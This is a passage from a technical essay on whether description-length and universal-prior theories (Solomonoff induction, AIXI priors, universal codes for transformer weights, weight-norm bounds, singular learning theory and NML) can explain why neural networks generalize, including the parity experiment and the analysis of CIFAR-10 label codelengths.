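Solomonoff's view has a problem, because any prior can be presented as somebody's knowledge. If we choose a machine that gives a one-bit program to the network that memorized random labels, we express great confidence in that network. To reject this machine, we need a way to tell knowledge from prejudice, and experience alone can't provide one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Consider a series of learning problems, each of which asks for a function that gives one of two labels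 to each of four inputs. There are 16 such functions. However many problems we have already solved, each of the 16 is the answer to the next problem in the same number of possible continuations of the series. We can learn about the next problem from past ones only if we already assume that the problems are related. The knowledge in Solomonoff's machine thus rests on an earlier prior, which also needs justification.

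### Universal priors that learn nothing

Solomonoff's method has an optimality guarantee for every universal machine. Its total loss in bits on any data exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on the predictor and the machine but not on the data. The choice of machine still matters, because very different priors can satisfy this guarantee. Leike and Hutter prove that mixing a universal prior with any other prior in the same computability class gives another universal prior, however small the original's share. On sequences of any fixed length, a universal prior can therefore come as close as we like to any computable distribution.

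For example, let R be the prior under which all ten CIFAR-10 labels are always equally likely, and let M be a good universal prior. Define a new prior

M′ = (1 − 2^(−200,000)) · R + 2^(−200,000) · M.

M′ is universal. As labels arrive, the weight of M relative to R doubles for every bit that M saves. R needs only about 166,000 bits to encode all 50,000 labels, so M can't save more than that. After the whole training set, the odds of M against R are still no better than 2^(−34,000), and M′ predicts almost exactly as R does. The optimality guarantee for M′ remains true, with constants up to 200,000 bits larger, but it is useless at this data size.

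The machine behind M′ is fairly simple. Describing it takes a description of the good machine, a rule for guessing, and about 35 bits to encode the number 200,000. The good machine can therefore simulate it with a fairly short interpreter, but the machine behind M′ needs an interpreter of about 200,000 bits to simulate the good machine. This is why Leike and Hutter consider limits on the interpreters in both directions.

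Their main theorems concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions that bring reward. A bad prior can permanently harm AIXI's performance. Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy and add to the prior an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again if the agent deviates. While the agent follows the policy, it sees no evidence against this environment, so the environment never loses weight. The agent will deviate only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than random guessing.

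The same construction undermines a proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine, but with a suitably bad prior it scores close to the minimum when the measure uses another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes close to the top score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration to the agent can lessen such failures.

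A network that learns from a fixed set of labelled images takes no actions, so it can't get trapped this way. For pure prediction, Leike and Hutter accept that any universal machine works in the long run. On a sequence that follows a computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, and changing the machine adds only a constant. But they also note that if the shortest program for the sequence on the chosen machine is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee that any of the first m predictions will be right. Image classifiers learn from finite datasets, so this caveat applies to them.

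### Three philosophical arguments

Daniel Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) concludes that theorems like the Occam bound give no support to a preference for simplicity. He argues that such a theorem shows that a learner who finds a short hypothesis that fits the data will probably generalize, but that the proof uses only the fact that there are few short hypotheses, so a parallel theorem holds for an equally small set of complicated ones. The Occam bound, for example, gives the same margin to every network with a 1,000-bit codeword, whichever networks the designer of the code assigned to that list beforehand. A good list differs from a bad one in having a network that will fit the true labels, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any network on the list will.

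Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard defenses of Solomonoff's method can't be used together. When critics object that predictions depend on the choice of machine, defenders reply that different machines lead to the same predictions as data accumulate. When critics object that the method is uncomputable, defenders reply that computable approximations exist. But Neth argues that these approximations don't always converge, so the predictors we can run may disagree indefinitely even though the ideal ones converge.

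Neth's premise rests on an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 and that Sterkenburg (2026) restates in *Solomonoff induction*. For any computable predictor of bits, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most a half. A program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern. Every computable approximation therefore fails on some computable pattern.

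For neural networks, the appeal to convergence is weak even without Neth's dilemma. Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. The difference between a sequence's complexities on two machines, divided by the sequence's length, shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, provided the machines are fixed first. But if the machines are chosen after the sequence is fixed, the difference can be any size. A training set has a fixed size, and the person choosing a code usually knows what it is.

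Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine to another, or one practical approximation to another. As far as anyone has proved, he says, Solomonoff's predictors are good because they eventually learn every computable pattern. The predictors for all universal machines share this property, and no computable predictor has it, so no practical approximation does either. Any reason for a preference has to come from outside the theory, and Sterkenburg thinks it will look very much like an argument for a particular inductive bias, meaning a set of assumptions that favours some patterns over others.

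He adds that for any computable predictor, someone can define a universal machine and limits on computation that make the predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff's method. So the claim that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction is informative only if it names a particular machine. Program length isn't essential to the method either. Sterkenburg describes a theorem showing that the same class of priors results if the machine's input comes from any of a wide range of other computable distributions instead of fair coin tosses, and under those distributions shorter programs need not be more probable.

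### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute simplicity. They instead use accessibility, the number of bits a person needs to point to something, given everything she already has. In their example, someone with nothing else to go on needs the full text of *Hamlet*, while someone with decompression software needs only a compressed file. Someone with an internet-connected computer needs a one-line command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

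To make this precise, they use a universal machine U with two inputs, a program and a string q called the oracle. The oracle holds all the information the observer already has, such as her files and a snapshot of the World Wide Web, and a program can look up any part of it. In computability theory, an oracle often supplies answers that no program could compute, but here it mainly stores data. The machine and the oracle together are the observer's information vantage point. In Alice and Bob's terms, q is side information.

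The prior M^q gives a string x the probability that U, with access to q and a random program, produces output that begins with x. The corresponding codelength is

KM^q(x) = −log₂ M^q(x),

which is typically slightly less than the length of the shortest program that outputs x with the help of q.

Ebtekar and colleagues then compare M^q with a rival predictor, defined by a program p. Let L(M^q, x) and L(p, x) be the numbers of bits that the two predictors need to encode x. The difference between them is the regret of M^q. The mutual information between p and x,

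MI^q(p : x) = KM^q(x) − KM^(p,q)(x),

is the number of bits that p saves in describing x for someone who already has q. Theorem 3 states that

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on U. The theorem holds for all data x and makes no assumption about where they come from.

We can prove the theorem by bounding KM^(p,q)(x). A program with p in its oracle can run p, so KM^p(x) is at most L(p, x) plus a constant. Adding q to the oracle lengthens the description by at most another constant, because a program can ignore q. Therefore KM^(p,q)(x) is also at most L(p, x) plus a constant. Since L(M^q, x) equals KM^q(x), subtracting gives the theorem.

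Suppose that x is the list of CIFAR-10 training labels, that q contains the images but not the labels, and that M^q needs 40,000 bits to encode x. A program with a copy of the labels predicts them perfectly and beats M^q by 40,000 bits, but only because it contains those 40,000 bits of information about them. A training script that can be fetched from q with a 200-bit command beats M^q by at most about 200 bits, since a program can't share more information with x than it takes to describe the program. Adding a long random seed to the script makes the program take far more bits to describe, but if the seed is unrelated to the labels, it adds almost nothing to the mutual information, so a bound based on the length of p would be much looser.

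A further theorem shows that if an r-bit program generates predictors from q and random numbers, their mutual information with x averages at most r bits plus a constant. The chance of exceeding that figure by 20 bits is below one in a million. Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that all physical processes, including engineers' thinking, are computable. They conclude that nobody can expect to find a predictor that does much better than M^q, though they don't promise that M^q will predict well.

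M^q is uncomputable, so it is a standard of comparison, not a method anyone can run. Theorem 3 also applies only to loss measured in bits, so it doesn't directly limit a classifier's error rate. If a predictor has to choose 0 or 1 and we count its mistakes, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q is wrong every time, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues regard such sequences as unnatural and leave a bound for other losses to future work.

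### What the vantage point leaves open

The oracle makes the constants from interpreters much smaller. If q contains a Python interpreter, a program for U can give its address instead of including it. In the encoding that Ebtekar and colleagues use, an address of about 2^60 takes 121 bits, compared with the 800,000 bits assumed earlier for a compressed interpreter. With 50,000 examples, 121 bits can add at most 2.9 percentage points to the Occam bound's margin. Ebtekar and colleagues say this resolves the question of which description language to adopt, because every known language is available through q.

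It does so only for someone who has already chosen U and q. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that we can build any finite oracle q into another universal machine, V, which behaves without an oracle exactly as U does with q. Choosing a vantage point is therefore formally the same as choosing a reference machine. They keep U and q separate because people have different information but could agree on a common minimal machine, perhaps one suggested by physics. They argue that the exact choice matters little if that machine also keeps the constants in their theorems small.

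That is reasonable for prediction but less convincing for ranking networks. Suppose U′ is U with a one-bit program added for a favourite network, and both machines have the same oracle, which contains every known language. The predictor based on U′ needs at most one bit more than the one based on U, so Theorem 3 holds for it with almost the same constant. Yet U′ ranks the favourite ahead of every other network. This is possible because the theorem limits the total loss of a predictor that averages over all programs, which does not determine the order of individual programs.

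Description lengths also depend on how the oracle is arranged. An item at address 1,024 takes 21 bits to locate and one near 2^60 takes 121, so moving two networks within q can change which has the shorter description. Ebtekar and colleagues touch on this in discussing Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Such a library is useless as an oracle unless its designer has put some books in special places, because otherwise the directions to a book are as long as the book.

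The choice of what to include in q is even larger. The CIFAR-10 training labels are on the Web. If the snapshot includes them, they take perhaps a few hundred bits to describe, and so does any network whose weights someone has posted online. To ask what a network learned from those labels, we have to leave them out. We must also decide whether to leave out other labelled photographs, networks trained on them, and architectures that researchers developed by testing on CIFAR-10. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is easily accessible today but would have looked inaccessible in 1960.

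Even information that everyone agrees to include can be supplied in two ways, either as data that M^q has already predicted or as part of its oracle. Suppose the past is a long run of zeros. If M^q has predicted those zeros one by one, it becomes nearly certain that the next symbol is 0. If the zeros are in the oracle and prediction starts afresh, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed value, however long the run. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that a predictor starting afresh has to allow for rivals that are judged only on the new data. Which method is better depends on whether we want a low total loss over the whole history or a separate guarantee for each new task.

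Some of these choices are less arbitrary than choosing one weight prior over another. What an observer has access to is largely a matter of fact, and two researchers who agree on U and q will assign every network the same codelength. If they assign a network different codelengths, they can look for the item in the oracle that explains the difference. But Theorem 3 holds for every universal machine and every oracle, so it gives no basis for choosing among them. Specifying the vantage point makes clear what a codelength is relative to, but it doesn't make the code canonical.

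## Can a universal code be built for network weights?

Two practical codes for weights can disagree about a pair of networks by any number of bits, but the invariance theorem limits the disagreement between two universal machines to a constant. If a code for weights had the same property, the choice of code would matter less, although someone would still have to pick a reference machine. Shaw and colleagues designed such a code for transformers. Musat (2026) proved in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that a standard measure of weight size tracks program length in a certain limit.

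### Requirements for universality

Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if, on every dataset, its shortest total codelength exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant, which can depend on the two codes but not on the data. A code is universal if its hypotheses include every function that a program can compute and, for each such function f, at least one hypothesis for f has a codelength within a constant of K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f.

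The simplest universal code uses programs as hypotheses and gives a program of ℓ bits a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ). The length of the shortest program for a function f, written K(f), is at most the codelength that any other two-part code gives f, plus a constant for that code's decoder. Both codes use the same number of bits to encode the labels given f, so the universal code's total is longer by at most that constant.

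A transformer can't satisfy the first condition, because it has a fixed number of layers and positions. Shaw and colleagues therefore define a family of codes, one for each pair of limits on running time (R_t steps) and memory (R_s tape cells). The family is asymptotically optimal if each code's shortest total is within a constant of the best total that programs can achieve under the same limits, with the same constant for all limits and datasets. As the limits rise, the bound falls towards the total of a universal code.

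### A transformer that runs programs

To prove that such a family exists, Shaw and colleagues built a transformer that imitates a universal Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a fixed table of rules. They built it with ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights.

The transformer's input begins with R_s extra tokens, called prompt tokens, whose positions act as tape cells. The network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. One number in each prompt token's embedding stores a bit of the program, as +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. Positions beyond the end of the program can hold any value, because the machine never reads that far.

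The other weights form an interpreter. Attention, the operation that lets one position read from others, fetches the symbol under the machine's head and finds the neighbouring cells. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, then applies the rule for that symbol, which may write a new symbol or move the head. Each layer runs one step of the Turing machine, and all layers use the same weights. Running R_t steps takes R_t + 2 layers, because the last two convert the output tapes' contents into scores for the labels.

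The prior gives probability 2^(−ℓ) to the weights compiled from an ℓ-bit program and zero to all other weights. The shortest codelength for a function is then exactly the length of the shortest program that computes it within the limits. A 1,000-bit program takes 1,000 bits to encode even if the transformer has room for a million. The interpreter adds nothing to the codelength, because it is the same for every program and Alice and Bob share it in advance.

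### What the guarantee leaves open

Shaw and colleagues note that the additive constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex, but real models and datasets are finite. They add that a transformer wastes much of its capacity for parallel and numerical computation if it imitates a Turing machine step by step. They treat the construction as a worst-case bound and recommend priors that are less tied to one machine.

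A bigger problem for comparing trained networks is that universality requires only one efficient description per function. The code may describe most weight settings very inefficiently, so Shaw and colleagues warn that it may be of little use for choosing among models that weren't trained to minimize their codelength under it. Their own construction gives zero probability to any network that the compiler didn't produce, so an ordinarily trained network has an infinite codelength.

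We can make those codelengths finite by mixing priors. Suppose Alice and Bob put half of the probability on the compiled networks and spread the other half over all weight settings according to a Gaussian prior. Compiled networks now take at most one bit more than before, so the family is still asymptotically optimal. All other networks take one bit more than under the plain Gaussian code. The family is also asymptotically optimal if Alice and Bob replace the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior. But the Gaussian and Laplace mixtures rank networks A and B from the earlier example in opposite orders, just as the plain codes do. For larger networks built from copies of A and of B, the disagreement still grows with the number of copies.

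If two codes meet the conditions for universality, the lengths of their shortest descriptions of any function differ by at most a fixed constant, but the lengths they assign to particular weight settings can differ without limit. To use the guarantee on a trained network, Alice would have to find the weights with the shortest description among all those that compute the same function, and no general method can do that.

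### A code that training can minimize

Gradient descent can't use a prior that is zero almost everywhere. Shaw and colleagues therefore also constructed an asymptotically optimal variational code, in which the prior is a mixture of Gaussians fitted during training. Hinton and van Camp had proposed a prior of this kind, but unlike Shaw and colleagues, they didn't count the bits needed to send the fitted values. In Shaw's code, groups of weights share one mixture and all layers share one set of weights, so the number of fitted values stays constant as the transformer grows.

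For the weights that store the program, the mixture prior has two equal, very narrow peaks, at −1 and +1. Choosing one of them takes exactly one bit. For the unused positions, the distribution after training can equal the prior, which takes no bits. The whole program therefore takes ℓ bits, plus a constant for the rest of the network. With a single Gaussian prior, each weight that stores the program takes at least 1.7 bits if Bob is to read its sign correctly 99.9% of the time, and more for greater reliability.

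Shaw and colleagues also analysed simpler two-part codes that fall short of the full guarantee. They considered three common techniques. Quantization restricts weights to a few values. With an adaptive prefix, Alice uses only as many prompt tokens as the program needs and tells Bob the number. With weight sharing, all layers use the same weights. The table gives an upper bound on the bits needed to describe a network that runs an ℓ-bit program, leaving out additive constants. O(ℓ) stands for ℓ multiplied by a constant, and here that constant is greater than 1.

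| Quantization | Adaptive prefix | Weight sharing | Bound on description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | ℓ + log₂ R_s |
| No | Yes | Yes | O(ℓ) + log₂ R_s |
| No | No | Yes | O(R_s) |
| No | No | No | O(R_s) + O(R_t) |

Suppose the program has 1,000 bits and the transformer has room for a million. With all three techniques, the program takes about 1,020 bits. If Alice writes each weight with 32 bits, it takes about 32,000 bits, and if she also has to send every prompt embedding, it takes about 32 million. Without weight sharing, the description also grows with the number of layers. Its length then reflects the size of the network rather than the complexity of what it computes.

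These bounds also depend on where the network stores its program. An alternative design stores it in the MLP weights, which hold much of an ordinary transformer's capacity. The number of MLP weights then grows with the square of ℓ, and Shaw and colleagues found that standard matrix compression methods would not remove the excess.

### The parity experiment

To test the variational code, Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The 100,000 training strings had 1 to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. They compared networks that started from random weights with one whose weights they built by hand using ALTA. All the networks in the table classified every training string correctly.

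| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Label loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Alice could send the 100,000 labels without a network in about 100,000 bits. The network trained from random weights takes 28 times as many bits, so it doesn't compress the labels under this code, and the description-length account gives no reason to expect it to generalize. The hand-built network takes fewer than 1,000 bits.

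The randomly initialized network did badly because the search failed. The hand-built network scores better on the objective by a factor of more than 3,000, but Adam, a standard optimizer, never got near that solution. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached 2.4 million bits for the weights, but it fitted the training labels poorly and scored 49.6% on longer strings. Shaw and colleagues found the same problem in a much smaller network that only had to copy four binary inputs. A hand-built solution took 99 bits in total, while the best of five training runs with different settings took 337. The trained network's fitted prior had collapsed into a single broad hump, whereas the hand-built solution had separate narrow peaks. The researchers suspect that this collapse partly explains why the search fails.

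The experiment is weaker evidence that the code is the right one. The 870 bits are only an upper bound on the shortest description. A network that computes parity for up to 20 digits and something else for longer strings might take fewer bits, and Shaw and colleagues didn't search for one. The hand-built network also doesn't use its prompt tokens, so it isn't running a program from them. Its attention and MLP weights carry out the parity algorithm directly, processing one digit per layer. Its description is short because its weights take only a few distinct values, and a mixture prior would encode such weights in few bits whether or not the code was universal. The result is evidence for mixture priors on one simple task, but it doesn't test the universality guarantee.

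### Weight size and program length

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, is far more common in practice than any of these codes. Musat asked how small the weights of a network can be if it has to compute a given function. He studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly until they decide to stop, and which gain an extra position at each pass so that they never run out of memory. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and lies below a fixed maximum size. His measure of total weight size is

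N = Σ (|w| / δ)^p,

where the sum runs over all weights w. With p = 1 it adds up absolute values, and with p = 2 it adds up squares. Let N(f) be the smallest N of any such network that computes f. Musat proved that the ratio of N(f) to K(f) / log₂ K(f) approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity.

In one half of the proof, we turn a network into a program. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing, so we can delete them. Each remaining nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so there are at most N such weights. To describe the network, we list the location and value of each one. Each location takes about log₂ N bits, and everything else takes O(N) bits in total. Adding a fixed program that simulates the network gives a description of f in N log₂ N + O(N) bits. Since K(f) can't be larger than this, N must be at least about K(f) / log₂ K(f).

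The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores an n-bit program in a square matrix with b rows, in which k entries equal δ and the rest are zero. The positions of the nonzero entries encode the program. There are C(b², k) ways to choose these positions, so the matrix can store any n-bit program if C(b², k) is at least 2^n. A small circuit with about 11b additional nonzero weights steps through the matrix using a row pointer and a column pointer. A fixed set of weights then runs the program. If b is about n / (log₂ n)², then k approaches n / log₂ n as n grows, and the number of other nonzero weights becomes negligible in comparison.

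The theorem holds for every p ≥ 1 because almost all nonzero weights in this construction have size δ, and each adds exactly 1 to N whatever p is. The theorem covers only the smallest network for each function, and only in the limit. It is therefore consistent with the previous comparisons, in which penalties on absolute values and on squares often ranked trained networks in opposite orders.

### What the limit hides

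A ratio that approaches 1 is a weaker guarantee than an additive constant. If two functions have complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,010,000 bits, a 1% deviation in the ratio is enough to reverse their order, and the theorem doesn't establish how large K(f) must be before the deviation falls below 1%.

The construction converges slowly. Its formula for k works only for programs longer than 65,536 bits, because for shorter ones the matrix has fewer entries than the program has bits. For a program of a million bits, the limiting value n / log₂ n is about 50,000, but the formula gives about 375,000 nonzero entries, 7.5 times as many. Some of that excess comes from a loose estimate in the proof. Counting the possible matrices directly shows that about 146,000 entries are enough. The reading circuit adds 28,000 weights, which brings the total to about 3.5 times the limiting value, before counting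 the weights that run the program. A more efficient design might need fewer weights at this length.

Musat also used the theorem to link weight decay to compression. If training finds the network that minimizes the label bits plus a suitable multiple of N, the ratio of the resulting function's total two-part codelength to the shortest possible one approaches 1. The right multiple is about log₂ of that shortest total, which nobody knows in advance. A rough estimate would do in practice, because guessing one million bits when the true figure is two million changes the penalty by only 5%.

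The harder requirement is for training to find the global optimum over all weights and all network sizes. Musat doesn't address whether gradient descent gets close to it, and in the parity experiment gradient descent failed on a far smaller search. A trained network may have a much larger N than the smallest network that computes the same function, so one can't infer K(f) from its N.

The half of the proof that turns networks into programs works for any network, not just an optimal one, and gives a description of N log₂ N + O(N) bits. Musat puts this length into the Occam bound to limit test error in terms of weight size, regardless of how many weights are zero. The resulting bound contains an unspecified constant multiplied by N, so it can't yet give a number for a particular network.

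### Small weights are not a universal prior

Musat shows that a prior favouring small weights need not favour short programs, even if the smallest weights correspond to the shortest programs. He considers looped transformers of growing size, with weights drawn independently from one distribution that may change as the network grows. The result depends on the expected number of nonzero weights.

If that number grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with N below any fixed value goes to zero. If it approaches a finite value μ, almost none of the networks ever output anything. To produce output, a network needs at least one internal coordinate with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero weight leading to the output. A few nonzero weights scattered among very many positions almost never meet this condition. With d weights in total, the chance that a network outputs anything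 or stops is at most about 2μ²/d. For 1,000 nonzero weights among a billion, that is 0.2%.

A universal prior gives every computable function a fixed positive probability, so a prior that yields only silent networks in the limit can't be universal. Musat leaves open whether the case with unlimited nonzero weights could still favour simple functions, since a network with many weights can compute something simple. Earlier studies of finite networks without loops found that random weights do favour simple functions, so the negative result may not apply to such networks.

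We also cannot define a prior directly from N by giving each function a code length of cN bits, where c is a constant. There are roughly 2^(N log₂ N) functions whose smallest network has size N, and each would get a probability of 2^(−cN). Once log₂ N exceeds c, the number of functions grows faster than their probabilities shrink, so the probabilities sum to infinity. This violates Kraft's inequality, so no prefix code has these lengths.

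### Volume in weight space

Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) approached the question through singular learning theory (SLT), which describes Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same predictions. The standard codelength formula contains the term (d/2)·log₂ n, where d is the number of weights. SLT replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which can be much smaller. λ measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as we demand a closer fit.

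Bushnaq considers a learner that starts with a uniform prior over a box in weight space, updates it by Bayes' rule, and predicts each label by averaging over the remaining weights. Pick any reference weights w\* and a tolerance ε. Let V be the fraction of the box in which the network's log-probabilities (in bits) differ from those of w\* by at most ε on every possible input. The learner's expected total loss over n labels is then at most

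−log₂ V + nε

bits more than that of w\*. The proof needs only the part of the average that comes from this region. The region has prior probability V, and each network in it loses at most ε bits per label compared with w\*. If V is 2^(−1,000) and ε is 0.001, for example, then over 50,000 labels the learner loses at most 1,050 bits more than w\*.

The quantity −log₂ V serves as a program's length. Results in SLT usually assume that all examples come from one distribution, but this bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including ones unlike the training data. However, it requires the networks in the region to agree with w\* on every input, not just on average.

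Bushnaq derives a matching bound for a learner that averages over programs with limited time and memory. Moving to another machine adds the length of an interpreter, as in the invariance theorem, but only if the new machine has a constant multiple of the original memory and can run for on the order of t·log₂ t steps where the original took t. With less memory or time, the best programs may no longer finish, so Bushnaq calls the bound only "somewhat invariant".

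For the bound on networks, the architecture takes the place of the machine. We would need a guarantee in each direction to show that changing from programs to networks matters no more than changing machines. Bushnaq conjectures that a learner using programs does nearly as well as one using networks, apart from the bits needed to describe the architecture. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) proved a similar result for Solomonoff's predictor, which has no limits on computation. For any computable Bayesian model that satisfies certain smoothness conditions, they built a single machine that reproduces the model's predictions for datasets of every size.

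That machine uses random bits to select a small cube in weight space and generates data using the weights at the centre. It divides the cube further as it produces more data, which keeps the error at step t to at most 1/t² nats. The errors add up to at most π²/6 nats, or about 2.4 bits, however long the sequence gets. Solomonoff's codelength for n examples is therefore at most the loss of the best weights plus λ·log₂ n bits, with a small correction and a constant for describing the model. λ doesn't depend on the reference machine, although the constant does.

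This is only an upper bound. If λ is 100, the second term is about 1,560 bits for 50,000 examples. If a 200-bit program outputs the best weights exactly, Solomonoff's codelength replaces that term with about 200 bits plus a constant, a total that doesn't grow with n. So λ doesn't determine program length. λ may also depend on more than the function being computed. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) embeds Turing machines in a continuous space of noisy machines and shows that two algorithms for the same function can have different local geometry in that space, so a Bayesian learner can favour one even though their predictions are identical.

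Nobody has proved the guarantee in the other direction, that a learner using networks does nearly as well as one using programs. Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since his definition of a network also includes families of polynomials that can't imitate a general computer. He tried to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can imitate one. The proof had to keep the unused weights from disturbing the computation whatever their values, and his attempts kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1. That factor makes the gap between the two learners' bounds grow in proportion to the program's length, so no constant can bound the gap for all programs.

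## Can a worst-case rule choose the code?

MDL researchers have their own answer to the objection that codes are arbitrary. Grünwald explains that the simplest form of two-part MDL allows any code for hypotheses, as long as the code doesn't change with the number of data points. Without that condition, Alice and Bob could reserve all their codewords for hypotheses that each predict one sequence of exactly n outcomes with certainty, and MDL would always select one that merely reproduces the data. With a fixed code, two-part MDL finds the right hypothesis in many settings once there are enough data, but in small samples the choice of code can still determine which hypothesis it selects.

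Rissanen's early papers chose the code for hypotheses by a worst-case criterion, but this meant cutting a continuous range of hypotheses into a grid. In 1984 he realized that he didn't need a code for hypotheses. By 1996 he had, for many standard models, a precise rule that assigns one code to a whole class of hypotheses.

### Regret and the NML code

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a class of networks, such as all those with a given architecture. Let P_θ(y) be the probability that the network with weights θ gives to a complete list of labels y, given the inputs they share. Once Alice has seen the labels, she can work out which network in the class would have encoded them in the fewest bits. The regret of a code Q is the number of bits it uses beyond that minimum:

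regret(Q, y) = −log₂ Q(y) + log₂ max_θ P_θ(y).

No code has zero regret on every list unless all the networks make the same predictions. Such a code would need Q(y) to equal max_θ P_θ(y) for every y, and these maxima add up to more than 1. Let S be their sum over all possible lists. Dividing by S gives a genuine probability distribution, the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution:

Q(y) = max_θ P_θ(y) / S.

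The NML code has regret log₂ S on every list. Shtarkov proved in 1987 that every other code has a larger worst-case regret. Probabilities add up to 1, so any other distribution must give at least one list a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that list exceeds log₂ S. The result also holds for labels when the inputs are fixed in advance, as *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) notes.

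For example, with two binary labels and a class containing coins of every bias, S is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 2.5, so the regret is log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits.

| Labels | Probability under the best coin | NML probability | NML, bits | Uniform code, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 2 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 2 |

The uniform code has no regret on 01 and 10 but 2 bits on 00 and 11, so its worst-case regret is higher.

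*Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026) contrasts worst-case regret with worst-case codelength. If Alice and Bob can use any code, minimizing the worst-case codelength gives the uniform code, whatever the class. Minimizing worst-case regret gives a different code for the coins, because the best-fitting coin encodes some lists in fewer bits than others.

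### A code without codewords for networks

NML assigns no codewords to individual networks. Alice sends only the labels, and log₂ S, known as the complexity of the class, is the same for every network in the class. NML can therefore be used to compare architectures, but not to determine which of two networks with the same architecture is simpler.

Grünwald gives an example from psychophysics, where two formulas relate a stimulus's physical intensity to how strong it seems. Stevens' formula is axᵇ and Fechner's is a·ln(x + b), both with added noise. Each has two parameters. Researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' still fitted better in 67% of them. Stevens' model class has the larger complexity, so NML selects Fechner's when the two fit equally well.

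S depends only on the predictions that the class contains, not on how the weights are written. Rescaled and reordered copies of a network therefore add nothing to S, although they caused problems for codes that describe the weights. Grünwald concludes that nothing about MDL is arbitrary when it compares a finite number of classes with finite S.

### Large samples and the Jeffreys prior

For a regular class with k parameters, the complexity for large n is approximately

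log₂ S ≈ (k/2)·log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predictions change when the parameters change slightly. For a biased coin the integral is π, so the formula gives 3.65 bits for 100 tosses, compared with the exact value of 3.72 bits.

The same square root defines the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to √det I(θ). Harold Jeffreys proposed it in 1946 for people with no useful knowledge of the parameters, and it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. For exponential families, which include coins and normal distributions, a Bayesian code with this prior has almost the same lengths as NML when n is large. The worst-case rule therefore leads to a particular prior for these models, and nobody has to specify which parameters they prefer. For a coin, the code with this prior assigns heads a probability of (j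 + 1/2)/(k + 1) after k tosses with j heads.

This argument doesn't carry over to neural networks, in which many weight settings give the same predictions. Urdshals and colleagues point out that the classical theory assumes this doesn't happen and requires the Fisher matrix to be invertible everywhere. In the one-neuron ReLU network, multiplying one weight by a positive number and dividing the other by the same number doesn't change the predictions, so the Fisher matrix's determinant is zero for all nonzero weights. The integral is then zero too, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the Jeffreys prior is zero divided by zero. Every hidden ReLU in a larger network causes the same problem.

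The formula also requires far more data than parameters. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, its first term alone is millions of bits, but log₂ S can't exceed 166,096 bits, because there are 10^50,000 possible lists of labels and each adds at most 1 to S. The NML code still exists for neural networks, and we can calculate its lengths directly.

### Classes that can fit any labels

Suppose that for every list of labels, some network in the class gives the whole list a probability of at least 1 − η. With K categories, S has Kⁿ terms, each between 1 − η and 1, so

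(1 − η)·Kⁿ ≤ S ≤ Kⁿ.

The code length for every list is therefore within log₂(1/(1 − η)) bits of n·log₂ K. Even with η = 1/2, that is a difference of at most one bit. For CIFAR-10, the NML code needs about 166 kbits for either the true labels or random ones, the same as Alice would need without a network. The description-length account therefore has no compression with which to explain generalization under this code.

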